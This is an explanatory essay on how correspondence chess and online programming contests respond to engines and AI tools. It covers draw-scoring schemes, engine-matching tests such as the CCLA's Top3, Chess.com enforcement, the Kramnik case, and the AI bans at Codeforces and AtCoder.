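Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in that final shows what he means. Pawns only move forward, so once they block each other their arrangement is fixed, and the other pieces can move around behind them for dozens of moves while nothing seems to happen. Edwards chose an opening that leads to such positions and that Osipov had previously handled inaccurately, and by move 27 the pawn arrangement was fixed.

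Edwards, as White, then planned to provoke Black into advancing the pawn on the edge of the board, and after that the pawn beside it three times, one square at a time. If Black made all three of those advances, White could regroup, line up both rooks on the other side of the board and overwhelm Black.

Black pushed the edge pawn on move 29, and the neighbouring pawn first moved on move 71. Edwards thought White could force the next pawn move as well, but only by manoeuvring for more than 50 moves, and the rules of chess let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards tried something else, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

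Plausibly, a person conceived this plan and no engine would have proposed it. Edwards never got to carry it out, so it is unclear whether it would have won. Osipov, defending with the help of engines, held the position, and the tournament table records the same half point that two people would have earned by copying their engines' moves. Edwards thinks that long manoeuvres like this may be the main hope people have left. If so, a score that counts only wins, draws and losses will rarely reflect what people add.

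### A point for each correct forecast

Marjan Šemrl of Slovenia, who won the 24th world championship, proposed scoring players on how well they predict their opponents' replies. A working group presented the idea in the ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (June 2024). That year's congress adopted it as proposal 2024-045, and it entered the rules in 2025. Organisers of individual round-robin events may now use it as the first tie-break.

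The Prediction Criterion builds on conditional moves, an existing feature of correspondence chess. A player can send a move together with a forecast of the opponent's reply and an answer to it. If the forecast is correct, the answer is played at once. The player can extend this into a long line of forecast replies and answers. Under the Prediction Criterion, players must enter at least one such forecast with every move during a set part of the game, and they score a point for each reply they forecast correctly.

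The working group gives two simple examples with opening moves. In the first, White enters one expected reply and an answer to it. Black makes that reply, and White scores 1 point. White's answer is then sent without a forecast of Black's next move, so White cannot score on that move. In the second, White enters a line of six expected replies. Black plays all six and White scores 6 points, leaving only Black's seventh reply without a forecast.

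The organiser decides when scoring starts and stops, and the working group found that moves 11 to 40 worked best. That gives each player 30 of the opponent's replies to forecast. A player who only ever forecasts one reply ahead can score on at most every second reply, for a total of 15, while a player whose first line is correct throughout would score all 30. If the opponent departs from the line, the rest of it lapses and the player enters a new one. The risk comes from correct forecasts, because the player must then play answers chosen many moves earlier.

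Before move 11, players would have to abandon their prepared openings to avoid being predictable, and White seems to have more equally good moves to choose from. After move 40, many moves usually lead to a draw, and the working group accepts that forecasting those moves would depend too much on luck.

After a drawn game, the player with more forecasting points gets one tie-break point. If they are level, Black gets it. The working group reasoned that this slightly offsets White's advantage of moving first, and that White also starts entering forecasts first. It also argued that players will fight harder and find it more difficult to collude if they cannot share the point.

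The ICCF's first wording (ICCF, 2025) gave the point to the better forecaster without mentioning who had won the game, so a player could apparently lose and still get the point. The 2026 rules give it to the winner of any decisive game. Players usually need more wins than losses to take a prize or title, but the 2026 rules suspend that requirement for ICCF-sponsored events using the system, so a player who draws every game can come first.

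Members of the working group tried the system in a test tournament. Every game finished by June 2024 was a draw, but the forecasting points clearly separated the players. Šemrl was delighted, and said that a correspondence player could previously start the engine, walk the dog for a few hours and copy the result to the server. Now Šemrl was analysing for long hours again, remembering the positions, and hardly daring to look when a reply came in.

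A coin toss after each drawn game would also separate the players. To show that forecasting measures skill, the ICCF would need to find that the same people consistently do well across events, and a small test among the system's designers cannot establish that.

Players can also use engines to forecast their opponents' moves. If the opponent uses an engine, the obvious reply to expect is the one an engine rates best, and a player could have a program write out the whole line. The working group hopes that players will respond by looking for moves the computer does not suggest. They can probably find some, because there are often moves that an engine would not play but does not rate as mistakes, as Blass pointed out in the forum discussion of the 33rd final.

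Choosing among harmless moves to surprise an opponent looks a lot like guessing, even though the working group insists that the system rewards analysis. If the luck in endgames comes from having many equally good moves, it must also affect any earlier position that has several.

### A point for the extra pawn

Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, has proposed dividing draws according to the pieces left on the board. In his system, described in ChessBase's *Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland to play match with unique scoring system*, a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The player with the higher total when the game is drawn has a "favoured draw".

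| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Win | 5:0 |
| Draw with more material on one side | 3:1 |
| Draw with equal material | 2:2 |

A player with twelve equal draws would have 24 points, and one who turned three of those into favoured draws would have 27. On the ordinary scale, both would have 6 out of 12. Using Rutar's points as the main score would also encourage risk, since a win and a loss together earn 5 points, while two equal draws earn only 4.

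Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland, two grandmasters of face-to-face chess, tried the system in September 2024. They played eight quick games over two days, with 15 minutes per player and five seconds added per move, according to ChessBase India's *Recap of Day 1*. People make plenty of mistakes at that speed, so we can learn little from the match about games in which both sides have months and an engine.

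A proper test of Rutar's points in correspondence chess began on 15 November 2025. Nickel organised it on the ICCF server with ten correspondence grandmasters and three senior international masters, the next title down. They play 78 games, and Rutar gave $2,000 in prize money. By the ICCF's measure of average strength, the field is stronger than those of the last three world championship finals. The points are used only to break ties. Nickel wants to learn whether they can be used to determine a winner and how they change the way people play. Nickel warned that results would take months, and none seem to have been published yet.

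Readers of Nickel's announcement on ChessBase found several problems. One pointed out that extra material does not always mean better winning chances. The castling line that Edwards turned down, for instance, led to a dead draw with a useless extra pawn, which would presumably have given White 3 points and Black 1. The same reader expected players to stop sacrificing pieces for an attack, because a sacrifice that led only to a draw would now lose them points. The reader also thought the share of draws would rise even further.

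Another reader expected games to drag on because players a pawn down in a drawn position would fight to win it back. Oddly, a player could also claim a favoured draw one move before losing the extra piece. Rutar replied that the tournament would not allow draw claims, and that correspondence players would behave rationally and agree on the obvious result. Rutar also expected livelier openings. White's first move becomes more valuable under this system, so an equal draw counts as a success for Black, and White has a reason to avoid dull play.

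Karsten Müller was more hopeful. He called the earlier tests quite promising and guessed that the tournament would have fewer 2:2 draws than top correspondence events usually do. He may well be right at first. When an engine calculates that a position is a certain draw, it typically evaluates it as zero even if one side has an extra pawn, so a person has to steer the game towards a draw with the extra pawn. But somebody could program an engine to count favoured draws, and then both players would have engines that play for the extra pawn.

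### Starting from an uneven position

Draws were also a problem in contests between engines. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the organisers choose opening moves that favour one side. Each pair of engines plays the opening twice, once with each colour, to keep the match fair.

According to *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion started by Uski (2025), the ICCF server had an event with TCEC-style openings by November 2025, for players rated around 2500. Williamson, who was playing in it, welcomed the change from events in which nearly every game is drawn. The organiser has to choose the openings carefully. If White's advantage is too small, engines will still hold the draw. If it is too large, White will always win, so two players who meet once with each colour will win one game each and finish level.

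A milder approach is Chess 960, which shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting positions. Players cannot rely on stored openings, but both sides start with the same arrangement. The ICCF added a Chess 960 world championship to its rules in 2026. Shuffling the pieces does not prevent ties, though. The seven finalists in a Chess 960 World Cup that ended in June 2026 played each other twice, and the organisers still needed an extra tie-break, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

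Players suggested other remedies in a forum discussion called *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (NNUE is a kind of neural network that engines use). One proposed giving the two sides different amounts of time, because an engine with two minutes does noticeably worse against a copy of itself with five. Another wanted to restrict repeated moves, as Japanese chess does. Time handicaps would probably achieve less in games that last weeks than in games that last minutes, since an engine that has already found a safe move gains little from another day.

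### Whether it is still the same game

One reader of Nickel's article argued that the rules of chess should not change just because the tools have ruined the play, and that correspondence chess has become pointless now that TCEC does the same thing without people. The reader asked why the ICCF did not simply ban computers if draws were such a problem, then answered that the ICCF could monitor their use only with statistical programs.

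Nickel partly answers this complaint by pointing out that leading players were already discussing other ways to score draws a hundred years ago, long before engines. The complaint also applies more to some remedies than to others. Šemrl's system leaves the legal moves and the main score unchanged, while Rutar's changes which endings are worth aiming for. Preset openings remove the part of the game that correspondence players have always researched most thoroughly. Players who took up the game to look for new opening ideas would be giving up a lot for a few more wins.

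It is hard to tell how many players have left correspondence chess because engines are allowed or because so many games are drawn. Lockwood (2025), in *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress; 2025*, estimates the market for the ICCF's kind of chess at "no more than a few thousand worldwide". Without comparable figures from before strong engines, this rough estimate for one year cannot show whether the number of players has fallen, or why. The Chess 960 World Cup had 74 entries in its preliminaries.

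The ICCF is short of money. Delegates to its 2025 congress considered proposals to abolish prize money and raise entry fees by half. Austin Lockwood put off major work on the federation's website, which is nearly fifteen years old and competes with commercial chess sites whose development budgets are thousands of times larger. In his report, Lockwood does not blame draws for any of this, but he warns that the ICCF can no longer rely on its official titles to attract players.

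## Chess organisations that kept the ban

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) still forbids engines in most of its games. Players must choose their own moves in its "Traditional" division but may use engines in its "Advanced" division. Server players in both divisions send their moves through the ICCF's website.

The Traditional division is much larger than the Advanced one. CCLA's *Tournaments in Play* lists 11 Traditional server events from 2025 and 2026 and two Advanced ones. All the postal events are Traditional. When the league set the prizes for a tournament in July 2026, it assumed 24 entries in the Traditional sections and 8 in the Advanced one. The two Advanced events follow ICCF rules and count towards ICCF ratings.

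Traditional players still win and lose games. In a four-player section from 2024, nine of the twelve games had a winner, though three of those ended because a player ran out of time (ICCF, *CCLA SSS2403, 2024 CCLA Spring Server Series #3*). In that year's Advanced championship, the top four players had drawn all eight games they had finished against each other by October (ICCF, *CCLA X24009, CCLA 2024 Advanced Chess Server Championship Final*). The ban explains only part of this difference, because the players in the Traditional section had ratings from 1547 to 1995, and uneven opponents draw less often.

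### The Top3 test

For years the league had a rule against engines that threatened offenders with expulsion. In 2016 a blogger, whose series of posts includes *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* (2017), searched the league's websites and magazine and found no sign that it had ever expelled anyone for using an engine. The blogger had proposed in 2015 that the league count how often a player's moves matched an engine's and move offenders permanently into a division where engines were legal. By 2020 the league had adopted something very similar.

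The CCLA set out the details of the league's test, called Top3, in its 2022 rules. An official, the Games Checker, first sets aside moves that reveal little about who chose them. These include opening moves a player could have copied from a published game. They also include forced moves, such as the only legal move, the only escape from checkmate, a move that avoids immediate loss of material, or a recapture that keeps material level. If fewer than ten moves remain, the game is too short to test.

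The checker then has an engine rank the possible moves in each remaining position. It must look at least 30 ply ahead, which means 15 moves by each side. The player has to stay within all of these limits:

| What the checker counts | Limit | Limit for 40 tested moves |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that match the engine's first choice | at most 70% | 28 |
| Moves among its first two choices | at most 80% | 32 |
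| Moves among its first three choices | at most 90% | 36 |
| First choices in a row | at most 5 | 5 |
| Moves outside the first three choices | at least 1 | 1 |

The last condition is redundant, since anyone who stays within the 90% limit has already played at least one move outside the top three.

Setting aside the opening could also let an engine's ideas through, because players may use databases full of engine-checked moves. In 2022 the CCLA allowed players to follow any published game from a face-to-face tournament, but only those correspondence games played before 1980. Moves copied from later correspondence games counted against them. Engine ideas still reached players through face-to-face games, because grandmasters use engines to prepare for them. The same blog describes a 2015 win by Wesley So that began with a knight sacrifice credited to computers, which a Traditional player could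 have copied legally.

### How often an honest player would fail

A limit of 70% on moves that match an engine's first choice looks reasonable when compared with the best players from before home computers. In the forum thread *engine question* (2009), one contributor checked the games of the top three finishers in the world correspondence championship of 1972–75. All three matched the engine's first choice about 60% of the time and one of its first three choices 82% to 84% of the time. But these are averages over nine to thirteen games per player, and the rate in a single game can be much higher.

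The limit on first choices in a row is far stricter. The table shows how often an honest player would break each limit, assuming that a game has 40 moves to test and that the player has the same chance of finding the engine's first choice at each move, independently of the others.

| Chance of matching the first choice at each move | More than 28 matches | Six or more in a row | Five or more in a row |
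|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.01% | 8.5% | 21% |
| 55% | 2% | 39% | 62% |
| 60% | 7% | 54% | 76% |

An honest player who matches 55% of the time would stay within the 70% limit in almost every game but break the streak rule in about two games out of five. A player as accurate as the 1970s finalists would break it in more than half of games. Under the league's current rules, from November 2024, even five in a row is too many, so the last column applies.

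Easy chess moves tend to come together, so streaks are longer than they would be if moves were independent. The league removes some of these easy moves by ignoring forced ones. In 2022 it also exempted players who started a forced checkmate or a material-winning combination of six or more moves. The exemption protects a player who finishes with a brilliant attack, but not one who plays six sensible quiet moves in a row.

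The blogger was too confident about streaks of moves that match an engine's first choice. One post follows a player it calls "Anonymous", who finished between fourth and sixth in five American events from 2006 to 2009. The player later asked the ICCF for a refund after discovering that it allowed engines, then returned in 2014 and began winning sections. In a game from 2007, the player matched the engine's first choice on 11 of 28 moves, never more than two in a row. In a game from 2015, the player matched it on 19 of 24, including 12 in a row.

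On the assumptions above, the odds of such a streak by chance are about 1 in 7,000 for a player who matches 40% of the time and about 1 in 200 for one who matches 55%, though the blogger called them "astronomical". A streak like this is suspicious in a single game, but a league that tests hundreds of games should expect a few from honest players.

In another of the blogger's examples, from an event without engines, White matched the engine on all 14 tested moves. On the last four, White only moved a knight back and forth between the same two squares as the game headed for a draw, so those matches are weaker evidence than four unrelated ones would be.

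Grandmaster Arno Nickel objected that an honest player might easily match an engine by chance in positions where several moves are equally good. The blogger replied that these positions are the most revealing. If an engine rates three moves at +0.08, +0.04 and +0.01 pawns, no person can tell them apart, so someone who keeps choosing the top one is probably using an engine. The blogger's argument is more convincing when a player matches the engine throughout a long game, but Nickel's objection is stronger if the game is short or the player has learned which kinds of move engines rate highly.

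The test is also easy to evade because its limits are public. In a game with 40 tested moves, a cheat can play 28 of the engine's first choices, four second choices and four third choices, and choose the other four moves unaided. The cheat passes as long as no more than five first choices come in a row, and still has a large advantage over an opponent playing without help.

### From permanent transfer to probation

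In 2022 the league tested games at random, after complaints, and before it awarded any Traditional prize. A player who failed once received a warning and lost any rating points gained from the game. After a second failure, the player forfeited that game and any others in the same section that failed the test. After a third, the league withdrew the player from all remaining games and moved them to the Advanced division for life. Players could not clear their record by leaving the league and rejoining.

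Reclassifying players the league believes used AI secretly has some advantages over expelling them. The league keeps their fees, and the players can use AI openly. Officials may also be more willing to act on imperfect evidence when the penalty is mild.

But this penalty is harsher on innocent players than on guilty ones. A player who likes working with an engine loses little by moving to the Advanced division, while an honest player loses the only kind of chess they wanted to play and must either use an engine or lose to people who do. The division also offers little to someone who cheats for easy wins, since opponents with engines rarely lose. According to the same blog, some engine users had entered no-engine events because they could not keep up with rivals who owned better computers.

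The CCLA has since dropped permanent transfer. Under its rules, revised in November 2024, a first offence brings a rated loss, the forfeit of any cash prize in the event, and a year's probation, during which the player may still enter Traditional events. A further offence in that year excludes the player from new Traditional events for a year. To return, the player must deposit $25, which the league refunds after a year without another offence. The player may enter Advanced events throughout.

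The league also changed how it finds cheats. The new rules rely on complaints and do not mention random tests or routine checks on prizewinners. An opponent must complain within a week of the end of the game and provide supporting analysis. The accused player sees that material and has 21 days to answer it. The complainant must provide "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probability that universities use.

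The current rules specify Stockfish 15 or later for Top3, which is fairer to the accused than the rules in 2022. Officials then were not allowed to reveal which engine they had used or how deeply it had searched, so a player who failed could not repeat the test. Search depth can matter. The blogger describes a move that one engine did not rank first at 38 ply but did at 39, on a faster computer. The current rules also leave most of the work of catching cheats to their opponents, who may not own the software or know how to use it.

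The league now prefers average centipawn loss to Top3, because Top3 takes a long time to set up by hand and is not sold commercially. Average centipawn loss measures how much worse a player's moves were, on average, than the engine's best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. The league treats 30 to 60 as normal for members rated below 2000, and 15 to 30 as acceptable in games between players rated above 2000.

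Two honest players can both have a very low centipawn loss in a quiet game, because it offers few chances to go wrong. Top3 partly avoids this problem. To address it, the rules require evidence from more than one game and advise against relying on quiet draws or very short games.

The new penalties are light, but there is little money to gain by cheating. The winner of a class championship final receives $20, and first prize in a Traditional section of the July 2026 tournament was $100. A small penalty may deter someone who plays for the prize money if there is a fair chance of being caught, but it will do less to deter someone who simply enjoys winning.

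### Pledges, databases and searches

US Chess, the national federation, also runs correspondence events without engines. Its correspondence rules (US Chess, 2021) open with a players' pledge to follow the rules, reply promptly and be courteous. The pledge requires no administration, but it gives officials no evidence to examine when somebody complains. US Chess members can now also enter some of the CCLA's Traditional events and receive US Chess ratings for them.

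Chess.com, a large commercial site, has a slow format called daily chess that works much like correspondence play. Its *Fair Play Policy* lets daily players use opening books but forbids engines, tablebases and any automated check for blunders, which is probably the hardest kind of cheating to detect.

Unlike the CCLA, Chess.com enforces its ban on a large scale. It closed 152,000 accounts in January 2026, or 0.52% of active users, after more than 1.2 million reports, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2026). The March *Fair Play Update* (2026) gives 130,000 closures, including 18 accounts of titled players. These totals cover the whole site, where most games are fast, so they do not show how well the ban works in daily chess.

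Chess.com has a fair play team of 30, according to TarjeiJS's *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. In the first three months of 2025, the site closed about 3,500 accounts a day, or more than 100 for each member of the team. People cannot be examining each case at length, so software presumably makes most of the decisions.

*Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the team reviewed about 28,000 appeals over the same three months and granted 0.2% of them, or fewer than 60. This could mean that the closures are almost always correct, or that an honest player has almost no chance of proving a mistake. Even wrongly closing one honest account in 10,000 each month would affect nearly 3,000 people, since the January figures imply about 29 million active users.

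Chess.com has added supervision for prize events. By early 2025, more than 500 titled players were competing in these events while on video calls and using monitoring software. Such supervision is feasible for a tournament that lasts an afternoon, but not for a daily game that lasts months.

Organisers of face-to-face tournaments can search the players. At serious events they check for earpieces and other electronics, as Oxera's *Depiction of Computer move?* describes, and also use statistical tests. Officials can judge the discovery of a phone much more easily than a percentage from one of these tests. In October 2024 FIDE provisionally suspended the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko over alleged phone use at the Spanish club championship. An investigator had found a case to answer, without having to infer the offence from the quality of Shevchenko's moves.

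Statistical tests for tournament chess are also better than Top3. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known ones. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) describes a screening stage that combines how often a player's moves match the engine's with the player's average centipawn loss to give a score from 0 to 100. The expected score is 50, and scores vary like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, so about two thirds of honest results should fall between 45 and 55. Screening only shows officials where to look, and a formal judgment requires a full test.

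*Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* explains the model behind Regan's method. The model predicts how likely a player is to choose each possible move, based on the engine's value for each move and a few numbers that describe the player's skill and correspond to chess ratings. The CCLA's limits adjust for skill only crudely. In 2022 they were the same for everybody, and the current rules raise each percentage by five points for players rated 2000 or above. A beginner who matches the engine's first choice 65% of the time is within the limit, even though that would be extraordinary at that level. A master who reaches 76% in a game full of obvious moves is over it.

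Match rates also depend on the software. ChessBase's *Let's Check Engine Correlation* describes a popular feature that counts a move as a match if any of several engines would have played it. The more engines the program uses, the higher an honest player scores, so someone who mistakes the result for the match rate with a single engine will suspect many honest players of cheating.

### Accusations in public

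Anyone with a laptop can now produce statistics that make a strong player look guilty of cheating. For two years, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik posted such statistics about named players' results in online blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. He called Chess.com's weekly event for titled players "Cheating Tuesdays". FIDE banned him in July 2026 for reasons given in its Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026).

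Kramnik's accusations relied heavily on long runs of good results. FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked several experts to examine his claims. One of them, David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their winning streaks were consistent with chance. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Tuesday games of Hikaru Nakamura or Daniel Naroditsky, two grandmasters Kramnik had singled out. Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood his method, which looked for streaks of "overperforming" rather than of wins.

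The disciplinary panel said that nobody could definitively refute Kramnik's method because he had never fully disclosed it. A majority ruled that an unvalidated method might justify a private inquiry, but not public accusations when FIDE had a confidential way to report suspicions. The chair, Khaled Arfa, dissented on this charge, arguing that publishing statistics is not an accusation and that there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. All three members found Kramnik guilty of bullying.

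The people Kramnik named suffered badly, according to them and their friends. The grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that he had panic attacks, trouble sleeping and suicidal thoughts, and that he quickly lost 68 rating points. Kramnik denies ever accusing Navara of cheating. Friends of Naroditsky said he was obsessed with proving his innocence. In his last livestream, Naroditsky said that when he did well, people now assumed "the worst of intentions". *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) reports that he died in October 2025, aged 29, from an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission did not claim that the accusations caused his death, and Kramnik rejects any link.

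FIDE's panel banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. Kramnik said later in July that he had appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (Life.ru, *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики*, 2026).

The CCLA had tried to prevent this kind of dispute. Under its 2022 rules, members were forbidden to accuse one another directly and were to report suspicions only to officials. The current rules treat each complaint as a private matter between the two players, and the board does not publish complaints or their outcomes.

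Keeping cases private protects people who are wrongly accused, but it also hides whether anybody is enforcing the ban. The blogger complained of this about the CCLA in 2016, and Kramnik defended himself by saying that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his requests to investigate. In 2022 the CCLA allowed itself to publish overall detection statistics that identified nobody. Regular totals of tests, complaints and penalties would let members see that officials were acting, but members could learn only from an outside audit how many of the penalised players had used an engine.

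## Programming contests and coding tests for jobs

The organisers of an online programming contest have less evidence to examine than chess officials, who can study dozens of moves by a player they suspect of using an engine. Each contestant submits only a few short programs, and a program's correctness does not show who wrote it.

*FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how these contests work. In a typical round on Codeforces, the largest contest site, people spend about two hours at home on about five problems. Each problem asks for a program that turns input into the right output. When a contestant submits a program, the site immediately runs it on hidden test cases. If every output is right and the program stays within its time and memory limits, the contestant scores. Otherwise they take a small penalty and can try again. After the round, the site adjusts everyone's rating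 based on their rank and the strength of the other contestants, much as in chess.

Automatic tests let a small team rank thousands of contestants. Pan and colleagues collected the records of 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025, which had 4.8 million entries, or about 14,400 per contest. But the tests check only what a program does. A reader of a blog post by Um_nik, a Codeforces round coordinator, described a cheater whom the site would have almost no chance of catching. The cheater picks a problem they had a 50% chance of solving alone, asks ChatGPT on a phone for the main idea, and then writes the code unaided, so the code is in their usual style and the result fits their rating.

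### How quickly AI overtook the contestants

In 2024, whether AI help would improve a contestant's result depended on the model. OpenAI tested three of its models on simulated Codeforces contests for *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). GPT-4o earned a rating of 808 (11th percentile of contestants), so most contestants would have done worse by copying its answers. The first "reasoning" model, o1-preview, reached 1258 (62nd percentile). Its successor, o1, reached 1673 (89th percentile), high enough that most contestants would have done better by copying it.

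A year later, an AI system beat the best student team at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the university championship. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The best human team solved 11, according to a post by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad quoted in Willison (2025).

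In 2026 OpenAI entered a system in an exhibition match at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site that attracts many of the world's best programmers. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system spent hours on two of the problems, and that no human solved the last of them.

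### Codeforces compares programs

Codeforces had no rule about AI in contests until 14 September 2024, two days after OpenAI announced o1. The site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, then banned contestants from giving any part of a problem to an AI system to get code or an explanation of the solution. They also may not ask AI why the site rejected their program, but they may use it to translate the problem, write routine code such as the lines that read the input, and complete the syntax of a line. Outside contests they can use it however they like.

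Codeforces compares contestants' programs to find violations. If two programs match, and the shared code was not public before the round, the site treats this as evidence of cheating. It did this before AI, and the new rule probably helped keep the method usable, because if AI were allowed, two people with identical programs could both say that the same chatbot had written them.

The obvious weakness is that a model can write the same solution in many ways. When a user pointed this out, Mirzayanov replied that Codeforces also could not tell whether somebody was getting ideas from a large team. He admitted that the site could not strictly enforce every rule online, but hoped that many participants would keep following them anyway.

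Codeforces removes some people from its results for cheating, so *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) goes a little too far in describing the Codeforces rule as unenforced. Pan and colleagues found that the site removed 2% to 3% of entrants in the two easiest divisions, about 1.8% in the second division, and 0.18% in the first, where the strongest contestants compete. These figures cover all cheating that led the site to invalidate a program, including copying from a friend.

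The removal rate did not jump after the AI rule, and it fell slightly in two divisions. Undetected AI use is a more likely explanation than deterrence, because models improved greatly over the same period.

Pan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of hidden AI use and found two. After the rule, a larger share of accepted programs were in Python, and more contestants solved problems at suspiciously regular intervals. Neither is strong evidence. The rise in Python may have come from newcomers who learned that language first. The timing test included contestants with only three accepted programs, which gave only two gaps to compare. If these contestants had solved the problems at random moments, their gaps would still count as regular under the looser version of the test at least one time in seven.

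The moderators' accounts are more convincing. One who works on Luogu, a Chinese site, told Pan and colleagues that the team could catch 200 people cheating with AI in an evening, but they would return the next week with new accounts. Other moderators had leaked solutions with a deliberately hidden flaw into the online groups where people trade answers. When a test case triggered the flaw, hundreds of programs failed at once, even though AI had rewritten them to look different. A shared, planted mistake is much better evidence of cheating than a program's style, because honest contestants are unlikely to all make it.

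Moderators also believe they almost never punish innocent people. In the records of ten contests on one site, they had reversed only a handful of several thousand penalties. But Pan and colleagues also report that sites rarely grant appeals in AI cases. As with Chess.com's appeals, a low reversal rate shows that officials seldom reverse penalties, and they could be wrong more often than that.

### What hidden AI use does to everyone else

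Cheaters can spoil a contest for honest contestants even if the site later removes the cheaters. In Codeforces Global Round 29, held in September 2025, more people solved a problem worth 4,500 points than one worth 3,000. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, attributed this to people cheating with AI. Contestants watch how many others have solved each problem to decide what to try next, so many honest ones skipped the easier problem and got stuck on the harder one.

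The clean-up may also have penalized innocent participants. One user complained that Codeforces seemed to have thrown out every correct solution to the hard problem by a low-rated participant. Um_nik, who had not taken part in the clean-up and was speaking unofficially, thought that some of the methods were "very questionable" and might have caught several innocent people. A site can reasonably suspect a beginner who solves a 4,500-point problem in five minutes, but it would not suspect a strong contestant who cheated on the same problem, so a site that relies on this reasoning will mostly catch beginners.

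It is hard to say how far AI has distorted ratings overall. In November 2024, AtCoder judged that AI had not significantly affected its ratings, though many users were unhappy and enjoyed the contests much less. Its announcement, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024), does not include the data.

Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably leave in practice sessions: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. Among users who had not reached the ICPC finals or the equivalent school olympiad, those whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT came out, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among those who had, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

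Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them and so learn less, while the finalists use it to practise harder. This is plausible, but people choose how they practise, and the pattern did not clearly become more common when either GitHub's coding assistant or ChatGPT appeared. Still, Yao found that AI users gained fewer points than others, at least among established users, which is the opposite of what one would expect if large numbers of them were cheating their way up the ratings. The users added from outside the finals had all reached a rating of 1400 at some point, so the study provides little evidence about beginners, whom Codeforces removes most often.

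Most contestants support the ban. In Pan and colleagues' survey of 207 contestants, 89% agreed that using AI in an official contest was essentially cheating, and 88% were willing to follow the organisers' rules. Only about 61% trusted organisers to enforce the rules fairly, and about half were satisfied with how organisers were handling AI. The survey may overstate support for the ban, because people who volunteer for such a survey probably care more about fairness than most, and cheats have good reason to lie.

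### AtCoder moves from permission to a ban

The chess federation moved towards open permission as engines improved. AtCoder moved towards restriction, and explained why in unusual detail in its announcements. It runs three series of algorithm contests, Beginner, Regular and Grand, in which a program either solves the problem or does not. It also runs heuristic contests, in which contestants are not expected to find a perfect solution and compete to find the best one they can.

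| Date | Contests affected | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Beginner | No pasting the problem into AI |
| November 2024 | Beginner and Regular | AI only for translation and faster typing |
| June 2025 | Heuristic | AI allowed, but no automatic mass generation of answers |
| July 2025 | Top division of Regular, previously exempt | Same as the rest of Regular |
| October 2025 | Beginner, Regular and Grand | No AI except for translation |
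| August 2026 | Short heuristic | No AI except for translation and approved code completion |

AtCoder changed the rules for its Beginner contests first because AI could already solve about half of their problems. It banned contestants from pasting a problem into a chatbot but let them describe it in their own words and use the answer. A good description gives the chatbot the whole problem, but AtCoder chose this rule because contestants could easily tell whether they were breaking it, as it explained in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024).

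AtCoder admitted that catching violators would "often" be impossible and appealed to people's conscience. It also threatened legal action and said it might bar whole regions or countries from some contests if many users clearly broke the rules. Barring a country would punish every honest contestant in it, which is a harsh way to enforce the rule.

In its harder contests, AtCoder at first allowed AI and promised to set only problems that AI could not solve alone. This meant the organisers did not have to police contestants, but they did have to know what AI could do. On 28 September 2025, AI solved the third of the four problems in Grand Contest 073. The contest's administrator, maroonrk (2025), apologised to all participants.

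Maroonrk had tested the problems on GPT-5 Pro, one of the strongest models then on sale, until the account ran out of queries. The model had failed each time, but maroonrk had tried the final wording of the third problem only twice. A model that solves a problem one time in five will fail two attempts in a row 64% of the time, and among thousands of contestants, somebody is likely to try again or use a different model. As far as maroonrk knew, only paid models could solve the third problem, so contestants who could afford one had an advantage.

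The rules had allowed AI, so maroonrk let the results count towards ratings and banned AI only from later Grand Contests. Within days, AtCoder tightened the rules for all three series, as it announced in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025). It also banned AI code completion, because it could not say clearly which suggestions were acceptable, and a tool might suggest a whole algorithm to someone who only wanted to finish a line.

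The current rules for algorithm contests (AtCoder, 2025) are so strict that they cover ordinary web searches, requiring contestants to avoid reading the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Contestants may give a problem to a chatbot only after a prescribed prompt that asks for a translation and forbids anything else. They may, however, use code that AI wrote for them before the contest began.

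AtCoder stopped allowing AI because AI could now solve contest problems without the contestant's help. In correspondence chess, players could for years still improve on their engines' play, and they enjoyed trying. In an algorithm contest, a person who pastes the problem into a model and submits its answer adds nothing. If AtCoder allowed this, the rankings would largely show who had paid for the best model. AtCoder wants to preserve the joy of working out a solution, and it evidently thinks an unenforceable ban does this better than permission would.

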